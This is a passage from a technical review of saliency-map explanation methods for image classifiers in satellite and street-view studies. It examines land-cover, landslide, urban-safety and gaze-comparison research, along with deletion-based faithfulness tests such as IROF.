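The finished maps marked villages, farmland and large clearings as human-influenced. Around Alvdal in Norway, the marked area grew between 2017 and 2020 as trees were felled. In North Ostrobothnia, Finland, the map also marked some forests, and a closer look at the satellite image showed trees planted in rows. This is a good use of a saliency map because it gave the researchers something specific to check in the image.

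The same map marked nearby peat production fields as protected. Wetlands make up 14.6 per cent of the land in the protected tiles and 1.1 per cent in the others, so the model may have learned to classify anything resembling a wetland as protected. This part of the map is wrong about naturalness, though it may describe the model correctly.

Stomberg, Reißner and colleagues (2025), in *Building consistency in explanations*, applied harmonising to land-cover classification using two satellite datasets, three convolutional networks and nine attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and occlusion. On average, harmonising raised the correlation between the methods by 0.18 and the micro F1 score by 12 per cent.

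The Pearson correlation measures whether the values in two maps rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The F1 score compares the maps with a reference land-cover map:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels that a saliency map correctly assigns to a class, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number it misses. "Micro" means that the counts for all classes are added together before the score is calculated, so common classes carry the most weight. A score of 0.50 would rise to 0.56 if the 12 per cent is a relative increase, or to 0.62 if it means percentage points.

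The F1 score measures localisation, and the correlation rises partly because of the harmonising procedure itself, so neither number measures faithfulness. Harmonising replaces every method's map with a lookup table based on the same features, and averaging removes much of the noise that made the maps differ. Two methods with the same systematic error will also agree more once that noise is removed.

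Averaging can also remove real differences between images. If a wetland feature raises the score by 2 in half of the images and lowers it by 1 in the other half, depending on its surroundings, its harmonised value is 0.5 for all of them. That value would be wrong for every image, even if nine methods gave the same result.

Stomberg and colleagues said in 2023 that their maps describe the model's average behaviour over the training data and don't explain single images. In a side experiment, they replaced the small head with a ResNet-18, and positive and negative saliency values mixed much more among pixels with similar activations. A feature's effect probably depended more on its context in the deeper network, which would make the average a worse guide to any one image.

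The 2025 paper also found that Grad-CAM was well aligned with the network's features even before harmonising. This is largely because Grad-CAM uses a single weight per channel, so two pixels of an image with the same activations always get the same value, even if the weights are badly wrong.

The 2023 study provides some better evidence from a variant of occlusion called activation space occlusion sensitivity. This method sets all pixels that fall into one small cube of activation space to zero together and measures the change in the output, so the head loses one kind of feature at a time. After harmonising, the pattern resembled Grad-CAM's, although the two methods differed in the strength of their positive and negative values. This agreement is more informative than agreement between two gradient methods because occlusion directly tests how changing the activations affects the output, but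 it supports conclusions only about the head's average behaviour.

In the doctoral thesis *Improving Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications to Land Cover Mapping*, Stomberg (2026) names the two-part network UH-Net and adds two methods that assign saliency directly to features, so their maps are already partly harmonised. Stomberg also maps changes in naturalness across the three countries from 2018 to 2024. According to the thesis, reliable explanations are hard to identify partly because attribution methods disagree. Harmonising reduces that disagreement, but it can't show which of the original maps was right.

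### Maps as rough outlines

Some researchers use saliency maps to reduce labelling work. An expert needs a long time to trace every landslide in an aerial image, but marking whether a tile contains one is quick. In weakly supervised segmentation, researchers train a classifier on these tile labels, turn its saliency maps into rough outlines called pseudo-labels, and train a second network on the pseudo-labels to draw outlines.

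Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Prompting SAM for Weakly Supervised Landslide Extraction*, used 630 training images from Hong Kong and 1,590 from Turkey, with pixels of about half a metre. They computed class activation maps and kept the pixels above 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, then drew a box around each remaining patch and marked its centre. They gave these boxes and points to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general network that outlines whatever a user points to, and used its outlines as pseudo-labels to train the final network.

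The table gives the overlap with hand-drawn outlines as intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

| Outline | Hong Kong | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels from points only | 27.33% | 41.80% |
| Pseudo-labels from boxes only | 48.51% | 49.56% |
| Pseudo-labels from points and boxes | 49.00% | 50.75% |
| Final network | 65.48% | 58.37% |
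| Final network trained with the best competing method | 64.78% | 54.68% |

The final network classified about 98 per cent of pixels correctly in both Turkey and Hong Kong, but this is a weak measure because most pixels contain no landslide. Wang and colleagues report an IoU gain of at least 3.69 points over other methods, though this holds only for Turkey; the gain in Hong Kong was 0.70 points.

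These results are useful for mapping landslides but provide little evidence about the saliency maps. They depend heavily on SAM and the final network, and the paper gives no overlap score for the activation maps alone. The overlap of the pseudo-labels was also about 50 per cent for any threshold between 50 and 170. The maps only had to place the boxes roughly right, and SAM could then find the edges without any information about why the classifier had predicted "landslide".

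A map can be faithful to the classifier without outlining the object well. If the classifier recognises landslides by the bare soil at the top of a slope, a faithful map highlights only that soil, while a good outline covers the whole slide. *Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a review, lists such partial coverage as a defect of class activation maps, along with highlighting objects that occur with the labelled one, such as a chimney in a photograph labelled "smoke". A map with either defect could still show correctly what the classifier uses.

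Context can be informative in overhead images too. *Multi-Modal Building Inspection via Perceiver IO Fusion of Satellite and Street-Level Imagery* (2026) tested what a model could learn about a building's roof from a satellite image with the building removed. For roof elements, the model reached a mean average precision of 0.696, compared with 0.939 for the best version, which used the building, its footprint and the surroundings. Some of what the model learned may come from the shape of the hole. But a model can evidently learn much about a roof without seeing it, so a faithful saliency map might well be bright outside the building.

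The conflict between the two goals is clearest in work on polar lows, small but intense storms over cold seas. In *Weakly Supervised Polar Low Segmentation in Sentinel-1 SAR Imagery*, Federici, Grahn and colleagues (2026) wanted to outline these storms in satellite radar images, but Grad-CAM mostly highlighted a few strong cues, such as the eye. They point out that a classifier doesn't have to use the whole storm to recognise it.

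Federici and colleagues used adversarial erasing to find the rest of the storm. They erased the bright region from the training images, trained a new classifier, computed new Grad-CAM maps and repeated the process, so each new classifier had to rely on other cues. In later rounds, with little of the storm left, the classifiers began to respond to the background. The researchers therefore allowed the outline to grow only near the region found earlier. In one example, this rule excluded a strong response to land far from the storm.

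The rule makes sense for drawing storms, but it would be a mistake when studying what the classifier uses, because a saliency map should reveal spurious cues such as a strong response to land. The combined outline doesn't explain any one classifier, since it joins regions from several networks trained on different versions of the images. Its accuracy is also hard to judge, because nobody has pixel-level outlines for these radar images and even experts disagree about where a polar low ends.

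Newer versions of class activation mapping are often tuned to trace object outlines. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports sharp-edged maps that follow the reference outlines more closely than Grad-CAM's maps do. *Shape Activated CAM Learning for Weakly Supervised Remote Sensing Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses knowledge of object shapes and reports mean IoU gains of 7.9 and 3.3 per cent on two remote sensing datasets. These gains are good reasons to choose such methods for segmentation but not for explaining a classifier, because a method that adds shape information could outline an aeroplane neatly even if the classifier had relied on the runway.

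### A few chosen heatmaps

In many papers, researchers train a classifier, show one or two heatmaps and describe the bright areas, without combining the maps. A recent example is *Interpretable Land-Use Classification Using ResNet18 and SmoothGradCAM++* by Jayanthi, Sathya and colleagues (2026), which uses UC Merced, a standard collection of 2,100 aerial images in 21 classes. The researchers report that their adapted ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of 91.0 per cent with preprocessing and 40.8 per cent without it.

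They explain the model with SmoothGradCAM++, which averages Grad-CAM++ maps over several noisy copies of an image, but the formula they print is for plain Grad-CAM. They write that the maps highlighted roads for "freeway", green areas for "golf course" and aeroplanes on runways for "airplane", and conclude from this that the maps validate the model's reliability.

The paper contains no test that could support this. It doesn't remove the highlighted pixels, randomise the model's weights or measure the heatmaps' overlap with outlines. It shows heatmaps for only one image, with and without preprocessing, and doesn't say how many maps looked sensible. Tests were available, since Klotz and colleagues published a comparison of ten evaluation metrics in July 2025, the month before Jayanthi and colleagues submitted their paper.

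The paper reports 98 correct predictions for tennis courts and 100 for aeroplanes, but the test set has only 315 images, or about 15 per class, so those counts must include images from outside the test set.

The chosen method also lacks the breakdown of the class score that plain Grad-CAM provides at the last block of a ResNet. Because it averages over noisy copies of the image, its map depends partly on images that the model was not asked to classify. Jayanthi and colleagues call the maps more stable and precise than standard Grad-CAM maps, but they show no comparison.

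Such a display shows that this method, applied to this model, gave high values to certain parts of the image. It can also suggest a hypothesis, for example that the model's "airplane" predictions depend on the aircraft. The heatmap can't confirm this, partly because each cell of the 7 by 7 grid is about 11 metres across on the ground, enough to hold part of a wing and the tarmac beside it. A much better test would be to paint over the aircraft with tarmac in every "airplane" test image, about 15 in all, and count how often the prediction changed.

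## What street-level studies conclude from the maps, and how people judge them

Most street-level labels, such as the name of a city or how safe a street looks, describe the whole scene, so researchers usually list the objects that the heatmaps highlight. A few have also compared the heatmaps with where people look, or asked experts whether they trust the heatmaps.

### From a heatmap to a list of objects

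Researchers usually train a classifier on street photographs and compute a map for each photograph with Grad-CAM or a variant. They then run a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a type of object such as building or tree, and count the objects under the map's bright areas.

An early example is *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization* (Shi, Khademi and van Gemert, 2019), which used about 76,000 photographs each of Tokyo and Pittsburgh. Four networks learned to tell the two cities apart, with accuracies between 98.18 and 99.98 per cent. Shi and colleagues kept the brightest parts of each Grad-CAM map and used a segmentation network with 150 object types to calculate, for each object and city,

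R = (highlighted pixels of the object) / (all pixels of the object)

If half of all the fence pixels in the Tokyo images are highlighted, R for fences in Tokyo is 0.5. Signboards and fences stood out only in Tokyo, while skyscrapers and ground stood out only in Pittsburgh.

The task was very easy, so this may not describe how the cities differ. The Tokyo collection has 12 views of each spot and the Pittsburgh collection has 24, taken at two angles. The paper describes dividing the images, rather than the spots, into training and test sets, so a network may have been trained on other views of the spots it was tested on. The difference in camera angles could also make the cities easier to tell apart.

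The maps also varied between networks. Shi and colleagues scaled each map from 0 to 1 and measured the average difference per pixel. It was 0.31 to 0.45 between networks of different designs, and 0.23 to 0.27, about a quarter of the full range, between two training runs of the same design. The object ratios changed less with retraining, so the lists seem more stable than the maps. But four networks that all solve the task almost perfectly gave different lists, so a list from one of them reflects that network more than Tokyo.

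Such maps are now easy to produce. *ZenSVI* (2024), a software package for analysing street-level images, returns a class activation map along with the scene type of each photograph. *SVIA* (2025), a system for anonymising street photographs, applied Grad-CAM to a city classifier with 99.2 per cent accuracy to find out what might reveal where a picture was taken. It judges the maps by their plausibility, accepting them because they "align with our intuition".

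### Large objects, small objects and their neighbours

Counting highlighted pixels favours large objects. Suppose buildings fill 40 per cent of the pixels in a set of photographs and receive 45 per cent of the heat (the total brightness of the maps), while signs fill 1 per cent and receive 5 per cent. Buildings rank first by heat, but a map with the same brightness everywhere would give them 40 per cent.

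Dividing by area corrects for this, as Levy Abitbol and Karsai did for land use in aerial photographs:

| Object | Share of pixels | Share of heat | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 40% | 45% | 45/40 = 1.1 |
| Signs | 1% | 5% | 5/1 = 5 |

Signs rank first when heat is measured relative to object size, but buildings have nine times as much heat as signs in total. Both rankings are correct, so a study that reports only one can make either object look like the main finding, depending on which ranking it reports.

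The ratio used by Shi and colleagues partly corrects for size, because it divides by the number of pixels in the object, but it also depends on how much of the image is highlighted. If the threshold keeps 20 per cent of the pixels, and the shares of heat above are shares of those pixels, the ratio is 0.23 for buildings and 1.0 for signs. Keeping more of the image generally raises the ratio for every object. In the Tokyo images, the two deeper networks had higher ratios than the two shallow ones for all the objects compared. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper networks learn more meaningful features, but the deeper networks' maps may just have covered more of the image.

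Dividing by area doesn't correct for heat that spills onto neighbouring objects. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a sign that fills 1 per cent of the image is about 22 pixels across, while one cell of a ResNet's last feature maps corresponds to 32 pixels. Enlarging the map spreads a single bright cell over an area 64 pixels across. Even if the network uses only the sign and the cell is centred on it, only about a third of the heat lands on the sign. The rest lands on its surroundings, probably a wall, so the segmentation step attributes most of the heat to "building".

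A map can also overstate an object's importance. If the network uses the brickwork and not the sign, the sign still lights up because the area around it is bright. Its enrichment could reach 5 if that part of the wall is five times as bright as the average pixel. This error is especially likely for poles, cables and street lamps, which are much narrower than a cell. Covering the sign and the wall separately would show which one the prediction depends on.

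### Dangerous streets in three cities

Bustos, Rhoads and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable, automated urban interventions to improve pedestrian and vehicle safety*, used the maps to suggest changes to streets. They labelled a photograph "dangerous" if at least one accident had happened within 50 metres, and trained separate networks for pedestrian and vehicle accidents in each of three cities, Barcelona, Madrid and San Francisco. The six networks classified 74 to 82 per cent of test images correctly.

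Those accuracies may be inflated. The photographs of Barcelona and Madrid are about 15 metres apart, so one accident can label six or seven consecutive pictures of a street. Bustos and colleagues put a random 90 per cent of the images in the training set, so nearly every test image would have a close neighbour there, often with the same label. A network could then do well partly by recognising the street. The team retrained only the final layer of a network that had learned from ordinary photographs, which limits how much it could memorise but doesn't rule out this shortcut.

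One study computed Grad-CAM++ maps for the class "dangerous" and overlaid a segmentation into 19 object types. For each type, it compared the heat in scenes with high or low predicted hazard to the heat across all scenes. In central Barcelona, people were associated with danger for both pedestrian and vehicle accidents. Visible sky was associated with safer predictions for pedestrians, and buildings with safer predictions for vehicles. Results in Madrid were similar, but in San Francisco the strongest sign of danger to pedestrians was the pavement.

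If "heat" means the total on each object, as the description suggests, this comparison can reflect how much of the image an object fills rather than how much the network relied on it. Suppose people fill 2 per cent of the pixels in dangerous scenes and 1 per cent across all scenes. A uniform map would then give people a ratio of 2 in dangerous scenes, even if the network ignored them. Bustos and colleagues restricted the analysis to the city centre because low-risk images elsewhere contained so much vegetation and sky, so they knew that the mix of objects affects the result. Dividing by each object's area within each group of scenes would have been a better correction.

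The link between people and danger is also hard to interpret because pedestrian accidents can only happen where people walk. The labels record whether accidents happened, not how many people walk there. A busy shopping street may have many accidents and still be safer for each person than an empty road. A network that uses crowds as a clue would predict these labels well, and its map could be entirely faithful without showing a planner how to reduce the risk.

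To suggest improvements to a dangerous scene, Bustos and colleagues discarded the brightest regions of its map, those with values of 0.7 or more, and described what remained by the share of each object type. They then searched the same city for the five most similar scenes with lower predicted hazards for both pedestrians and vehicles, and used the differences between these scenes and the original as suggested changes. Overall, the suggestions were to have less road and building and more greenery and open sky, and many of the example pairs involved removing objects from pavements.

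The predicted hazard fell, sometimes by a lot, but the search accepted only scenes where it was lower. For comparison, the researchers ran a search based on similarity alone, which produced no improvement on average. That comparison shows the effect of requiring a lower hazard, but testing whether the heatmaps helped would need a search with the same requirement that discarded random regions instead. Bustos and colleagues present the method as an aid to planners, who would judge which suggestions are realistic. Planners would also have to judge whether the suggestions would prevent any accidents, since the study doesn't test that.

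### Which objects make a street look safe or wealthy

Some researchers do without a segmentation network and name the highlighted objects themselves. Sangers, van Gemert and van Cranenburgh (2022) did so in *Explainability of Deep Learning Models for Urban Space Perception* because segmentation networks recognise only a fixed list of objects. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Place Pulse 2.0, a set of online ratings of street views from 56 cities. One person then looked at the Grad-CAM maps of the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images for safety, wealth and depressingness, and noted each highlighted object once per image.

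The table shows some of the counts, each out of 50 images.

| Highlighted object | Images | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Safest | 30 | 41 |
| Trees | Least safe | 0 | 18 |
| Cables | Least safe | 21 | 0 |
| Tunnel roofs | Least safe | 0 | 16 |
| Sky | Wealthiest | 0 | 49 |
| Sky | Least wealthy | 0 | 21 |

The ResNet's maps also highlighted corrugated sheets and window blinds in some of the most depressing scenes. Sangers and colleagues count such finds as a benefit of working by hand. That seems fair, since a researcher who had never thought of overhead cables now has a hypothesis to test.

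The counts are weak evidence about what the networks use, though, because the study doesn't report how many of the 50 images contained each object. If trees were visible in 45 of the safest scenes, the maps might highlight them in 30 by chance. Sangers and colleagues warn that common objects such as cars, roads and trees are more likely to be on the list for this reason.

Naming the objects by hand also involves a lot of judgement. A cable may be only a pixel or two wide, and most of the surrounding cell would be sky or wall. When such a cell is highlighted, an annotator can't tell from the map whether to write "cable" or "sky". The two networks' lists for wealth differ most over the sky. Some of that difference could come from how one person described highlighted areas of different sizes, since the transformer's were generally larger. Some could also come from the images, if they were each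 network's own highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

Sangers and colleagues also tried Eigen-CAM, Ablation-CAM (which switches off one feature map at a time and measures the effect on the output) and attention rollout. They chose Grad-CAM because its highlights overlapped most closely with objects, and they later concluded that transformers suit this kind of analysis better, partly for the same reason. Both choices favour maps that highlight things people can easily name. If a network relies on the texture of the whole scene, the method whose highlights best match objects could be the most misleading.

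They caution that a feature that predicts a score may not cause it. In their example, small birds make a place feel wealthy to people, but the birds avoid open spaces and are too small for the model to detect. The model would correctly learn that open spaces predict a low wealth score, but building on them might not make the place feel much wealthier unless the birds also came.

### Comparing the maps with where people look

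For labels such as perceived safety, the model predicts a human reaction. *Decoding human safety perception with eye-tracking systems, street view images, and explainable AI* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared saliency maps with people's gaze. The researchers set up eye trackers at four places in Helsingborg, Sweden, and invited passers-by to take part. Each of the 127 participants saw ten pairs of street views, drawn from 300 images of the city, and chose the place in each pair that looked safer. The researchers then combined the participants' gaze data into one heatmap per image.

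Participants spent little time looking at the sky, although it fills a large part of many pictures. They paid far more attention to vehicles, signboards and stairways than the size of these objects would suggest. Kang and colleagues use this finding to criticise studies that explain perceptions by the percentage of the image each object fills. The criticism applies equally to counting objects under a heatmap.

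They then took a convolutional network trained on the safety judgements of more than 2,000 Stockholm residents and computed saliency maps for it with seven methods. They used three measures to compare these with the gaze maps. L2 loss is based on the differences between corresponding pixels. LPIPS estimates how similar the two heatmaps look to a person by comparing features that a pretrained network extracts from them. Cosine similarity compares how the two maps distribute attention over 150 types of object. A closer match gives a lower L2 loss and LPIPS score, and a higher cosine similarity.

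| Method | L2 loss | LPIPS | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrad-CAM | 0.3285 | 0.5739 | 0.0161 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.3512 | 0.5478 | 0.0143 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.4232 | 0.5855 | 0.0132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.4357 | 0.5896 | 0.0130 |
| HiResCAM | 0.4386 | 0.5688 | 0.0127 |
| Score-CAM | 0.4631 | 0.5806 | 0.0100 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.4998 | 0.5891 | 0.0100 |

XGrad-CAM and Eigen-CAM came closest to the gaze maps on L2 loss and cosine similarity. On LPIPS, Eigen-CAM was again closest, but HiResCAM was second. Kang and colleagues conclude that XGrad-CAM and Eigen-CAM align best with human perception and may be more trustworthy if gaze is the benchmark.

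Even the best methods produced maps that were not close to people's gaze. Cosine similarity is 1 when two maps divide attention among objects in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no objects in common. All seven values lie between 0.010 and 0.016, which, taken at face value, means that the maps and the gaze had almost nothing in common. These values are surprisingly low, because even clear disagreement usually gives a much higher number. If people look at cars twice as much as doors and the model's map gives doors twice the weight of cars, the similarity is still 0.8. The paper describes the compared quantity once as the average attention to each object and once as the proportions of objects, so something in the calculation may explain the small values.

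The L2 loss has a different weakness, because a map can score well by being mostly dark. Suppose a gaze map is 1 on a tenth of the pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the loss is the root mean squared difference. A blank map scores √0.1 = 0.32. A map that covers the whole gaze area, plus an extra area twice that size, scores √0.2 = 0.45, which is worse. A ranking by L2 loss may therefore partly reflect how much of the image each method highlights. Kang and colleagues examined some of Eigen-CAM's poor matches and found that it often highlighted several vehicles where people had looked at only one or two.

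The paper has no baseline for judging its scores. Comparing one participant's gaze with another's would give a realistic upper limit, and a plain bright spot in the middle of each image would give a lower limit. People also disagree about safety. Che, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Subjective Urban Perception with Human Gaze*, recorded 96 people looking at 2,248 Place Pulse images, with about five people rating each image. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.370 for safety, 0.504 for wealth and 0.170 for boredom. A single gaze map per image can therefore combine the gaze of people who found the street safe with that of people who didn't.

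### What a match with gaze can tell

Kang and colleagues have a reasonable case for using gaze. Urban researchers often use maps like these to infer which features make *people* feel safe, and some have treated the maps as ground truth. If a map highlights a path that nobody looked at, a planner who repaves it to reassure pedestrians may waste money. Eye tracking also records behaviour as it happens, so it doesn't rely on people explaining their choices afterwards.

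But a map's agreement with people's gaze measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. The network was trained only to predict which pictures people preferred, and it could do so from cues that people ignore. The sky may be one such cue. Participants in Helsingborg hardly looked at it, yet the maps for the transformer that Sangers and colleagues trained highlighted it in 49 of the 50 wealthiest scenes. If that transformer does rely on the sky, a faithful map would match people's gaze badly, and a method that wrongly highlighted the parked cars instead would match it better.

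The problem is especially clear with Eigen-CAM, which doesn't use the class score. Replacing the network's final layer with random weights would make its safety scores meaningless, but every Eigen-CAM map would stay the same, and so would its similarity to human gaze. A good match may mean that the network's features respond strongly to things people also look at, but it can't show that the safety score depends on those things.

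Gaze is also an imperfect guide to people's reasons. People can take in the openness of a street without looking directly at the sky, and they may look at a sign because it has writing on it. Che and colleagues found that people who rated scenes as safe had spent more of their viewing time on vegetation. As with heat on objects, this could be because those scenes contained more vegetation, since the study measured each object's share of viewing time without correcting for its size. They describe the analysis as exploratory and don't claim that looking at vegetation causes the judgement.

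### What experts in Amsterdam thought

Another way to judge explanations is to ask the people who might use them. *Perceptive Visual Urban Analytics is Not (Yet) Suitable for Municipalities* (Alpherts, Ghebreab and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 51 experts about models that link street views to house prices in Amsterdam. Nineteen worked for the municipalities of Amsterdam and Rotterdam, 18 were computer vision researchers and 14 studied responsible AI. The models used 323,124 panoramas from 2019, each split into four views, and prices per square metre grouped into 12 bands.

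The survey compared three explanation methods. Patch-Doersch, an older method, finds groups of similar-looking image patches typical of expensive or cheap areas. ProtoPNet is a network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with examples learned in training. Suel-IBA combines a VGG-16 network with heatmaps from information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which restricts the information passing through one of the network's layers to find which parts of the image the prediction depends on. The survey didn't test Grad-CAM, so its results don't apply directly to that method, although the heatmaps look similar.

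After seeing six explanations from each method, the experts rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to understand the relationship between visual elements and house prices.

| Method | Mean trust | Exact price band correct | Within one band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-Doersch | 5.67 | makes no predictions | makes no predictions |
| ProtoPNet | 4.84 | 16% | 33% |
| Suel-IBA heatmaps | 4.16 | 32% | 70% |

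Only the difference between Patch-Doersch and the heatmaps was statistically significant. More than half of the experts said they would not use the heatmap method in their work. The survey included only correct predictions, which probably raised the scores of all three methods.

The experts trusted the heatmaps least, although the heatmaps explained the network that predicted prices best. The experts' favourite was Patch-Doersch, which can't predict prices at all. Its neat rows of similar gables looked convincing, but most of its groups came from a single neighbourhood, which would be hard to spot from the patches. Prices in Amsterdam are highest around the centre, so the method had often learned to recognise a district instead of finding features that go with high prices in general.

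Several experts complained that the heatmaps marked the car carrying the camera, along with tyres, bicycles and random bits of street. One wrote that the car "clearly" shouldn't count and that this lowered their trust in the model. If the network does use the camera car, the map has correctly exposed a spurious cue and the network deserves the distrust; otherwise the map is at fault. The survey can't distinguish these cases, but painting over the car in every image and comparing the predictions would. This would be easy because the car stays in roughly the same place in the frame.

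The experts also worried about confirmation bias, because a heatmap can look sensible without showing what the network responds to. When a bright patch covers a window, a viewer who thinks large windows are a sign of wealth will see that belief confirmed, even though the network may be responding to the brickwork around the frame. One expert said of the highlighted areas that "there is no way to verify what that means". Alpherts and colleagues make the same point about car tyres, which their maps often highlighted and which might be a reliable predictor or a coincidence.

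### Changing the street and measuring the effect

Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, tested street-level maps by changing the images. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100,000 crowdsourced photographs to recognise whether a scene was in France, India or Japan. It was right on 86.3 per cent of the 600 images they used for the test. They computed maps with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of an image. A segmentation model then divided the scene into object-like pieces, and they drew boxes around the pieces with the most saliency.

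They covered these boxes and measured how far the accuracy fell, then kept only the boxes and measured how much accuracy remained. For comparison, they repeated both steps ten times per image with random boxes of similar size and total area. With every combination of methods they tried, the chosen boxes mattered more for the network's accuracy than the random ones.

This is much better evidence than a list of objects, because it comes from the network's own responses. The claim it supports is fairly modest, though, because random boxes are a weak comparison. Many would land on sky or empty road, whereas the segmentation model picks out cars, walls and signs. Using boxes around randomly chosen objects would be a harder test, and would show how much of the advantage comes from the saliency maps. The amount covered also mattered. One segmentation model did poorly when its boxes were covered,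 and Durrieu and colleagues attribute this to the model finding few pieces, so that less of the image was hidden.

Other researchers edit the scene instead of using a saliency map. Tang and Law (2026), in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, used an image generator to make one small change at a time to 50 street scenes from five cities, such as removing litter or adding a little greenery. A second AI model checked that each edit looked realistic and left the rest of the scene unchanged, and 177 of 250 proposed edits passed. They then measured how much the edits changed the 0-to-10 safety score given by a transformer trained on Place Pulse.

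| Edit | Number of valid edits | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Repainting a pedestrian crossing | 15 | +0.77 |
| Adding greenery | 32 | +0.65 |
| Cleaning surfaces | 38 | +0.35 |
| Removing litter | 25 | +0.30 |
| Repairing lights | 8 | −0.23 |
| Pruning trees | 14 | −0.25 |

A saliency map could have highlighted the trees in these scenes, but it wouldn't have shown that adding greenery raises the score and pruning tends to lower it. Tang and Law suspect that the model has learned a simple rule that more green means safer. Pruning can make a real street feel safer by opening up the view, so people may well disagree with the model, though the effect of pruning on the score was too uncertain to rule out zero.

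When the generator repaints a crossing, it may also clean up the whole picture slightly, and the model checking the result may miss this. Asking the generator to redraw a scene without changing anything would show how much of the average rise of 0.37 comes from the redrawing. Tang and Law use the scores to choose edits for a later study with people, and don't claim to have measured what makes anyone feel safe.

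Studies of people can use the same approach. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) removed pedestrians and vehicles from street views by inpainting and compared how people responded to the two versions. The results suggest that assessments that treat streets as static may underestimate how lively they are, although the experiment was small and took place in one city. Showing such pairs to both people and a model would compare them more directly than matching heatmaps with gaze, because it would show whether the same change affects both judgements, and in the same direction.

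## Testing maps by removing pixels

A deletion test removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those a saliency map ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall early because those pixels matter most to the model. Unlike a comparison with outlines or with people's gaze, the test measures how the model responds, but the result depends heavily on how the pixels are removed.

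### Deletion and insertion curves

A test can remove pixels in two orders. Most relevant first (MoRF) starts with the brightest part of the map, so if the map is faithful, the classifier's output falls steeply early on. Least relevant first (LeRF) starts with the darkest part, so the output should stay high until nearly all the pixels are gone.

Suppose a tile has four segments that contribute 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to an output of 0.8, and a map ranks them correctly. Covering them one after another gives these outputs:

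| Segments covered | MoRF | LeRF | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Researchers usually report the area under the curve, which is roughly the mean of each column:

AUC = (1/(n + 1)) Σₛ f(xₛ)

xₛ is the image with the first s of n segments covered. A good map has a low MoRF area and a high LeRF area. Reversing a map's ranking would swap its values in the two columns. The random column is needed for comparison because some models' confidence drops at the first black square, which gives every map a low MoRF area.

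An insertion test starts from a fully covered image and restores the most relevant parts first, so a faithful map makes the class score rise quickly and gives a large area under the curve. If both tests use the same baseline value, the insertion test is the LeRF test run backwards. For example, restoring the most relevant of four segments produces the same image as covering the three least relevant.

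The deletion and insertion tests differ more when they use different baseline values. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, follow a common convention of using zero for deletion and a blur for insertion, and subtract the deletion area from the insertion area. They describe deletion in the usual way, but their printed formula removes the least relevant pixels first and subtracts the output from 1. This gives the insertion curve upside down, so anyone who copied the formula would measure one removal order twice.

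### IROF and Faithfulness Estimate

Removing single pixels often changes little, because neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, remove whole segments instead. Their test, iterative removal of features, has four steps:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar colour.
2. Rank the segments by their average value on the map.
3. Replace them one by one, highest first, with the mean colour of the dataset, and record the class's output each time.
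4. Divide every output by the original one and take the area *over* the curve.

As a formula for one image,

IROF = 1 − (1/(n + 1)) Σₛ f(xₛ)/f(x)

In the example, the ratios are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. Their mean is 0.375, so IROF is 0.625. A random order gives 0.5, and higher values are better.

Klotz and colleagues print the formula without the "1 −", so it gives the average confidence that remains, but they still say that a higher value means a faster drop. With their formula, the correct map in the example would get 0.375 and the backwards map 0.625. Their published scores almost certainly follow the original definition, because random maps have the lowest IROF on all three of their datasets. Under the printed formula, that would mean every explanation method they tested did worse than random maps.

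Which map scores best can depend on whether the test removes pixels or segments. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that a map that finds the few pixels whose removal is most disruptive may do very well when pixels are removed singly but less well on IROF, which removes segments. The reverse may hold for a map that finds the right regions.

Rieger and Hansen checked whether their test, IROF, distinguished a plain gradient map from a random one. On forty photographs, IROF with the mean colour separated them clearly (p = 0.0000036), while removing single pixels barely did (p = 0.042). They state that all the tests gave p-values below 0.05, but their table lists 0.12 for IROF with black segments. The baseline value evidently mattered a great deal even in this comparison.

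They also scored maps made by a Sobel filter, which marks edges and does not use the network. On a ResNet-50, random maps scored 65.5, the Sobel filter 75.6 and Grad-CAM 78.5, so the Sobel filter's lead over random maps was more than three quarters of Grad-CAM's. On skin photographs, the Sobel filter beat three explanation methods: LIME, plain gradients and integrated gradients. A study that compares a method only with random maps can make it look much better than it is.

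Faithfulness Estimate works differently. It covers groups of K pixels and checks whether groups with higher values on the map cause larger drops:

FE = corr( Σ map values in V, f(x) − f(x with V covered) )

V is the group of covered pixels, and corr is the Pearson correlation over several groups. If three groups have map totals of 6, 3 and 1, and covering them lowers the output by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the correlation is 1.

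If the class fills the tile, covering any one group hardly matters, and the drops might be 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The correlation is then −0.99, nearly the worst possible score, even though all three drops are negligible. Klotz and colleagues warn that the measure becomes numerically unstable in such cases, which are common in land-cover tiles.

### Tests that share occlusion's faults

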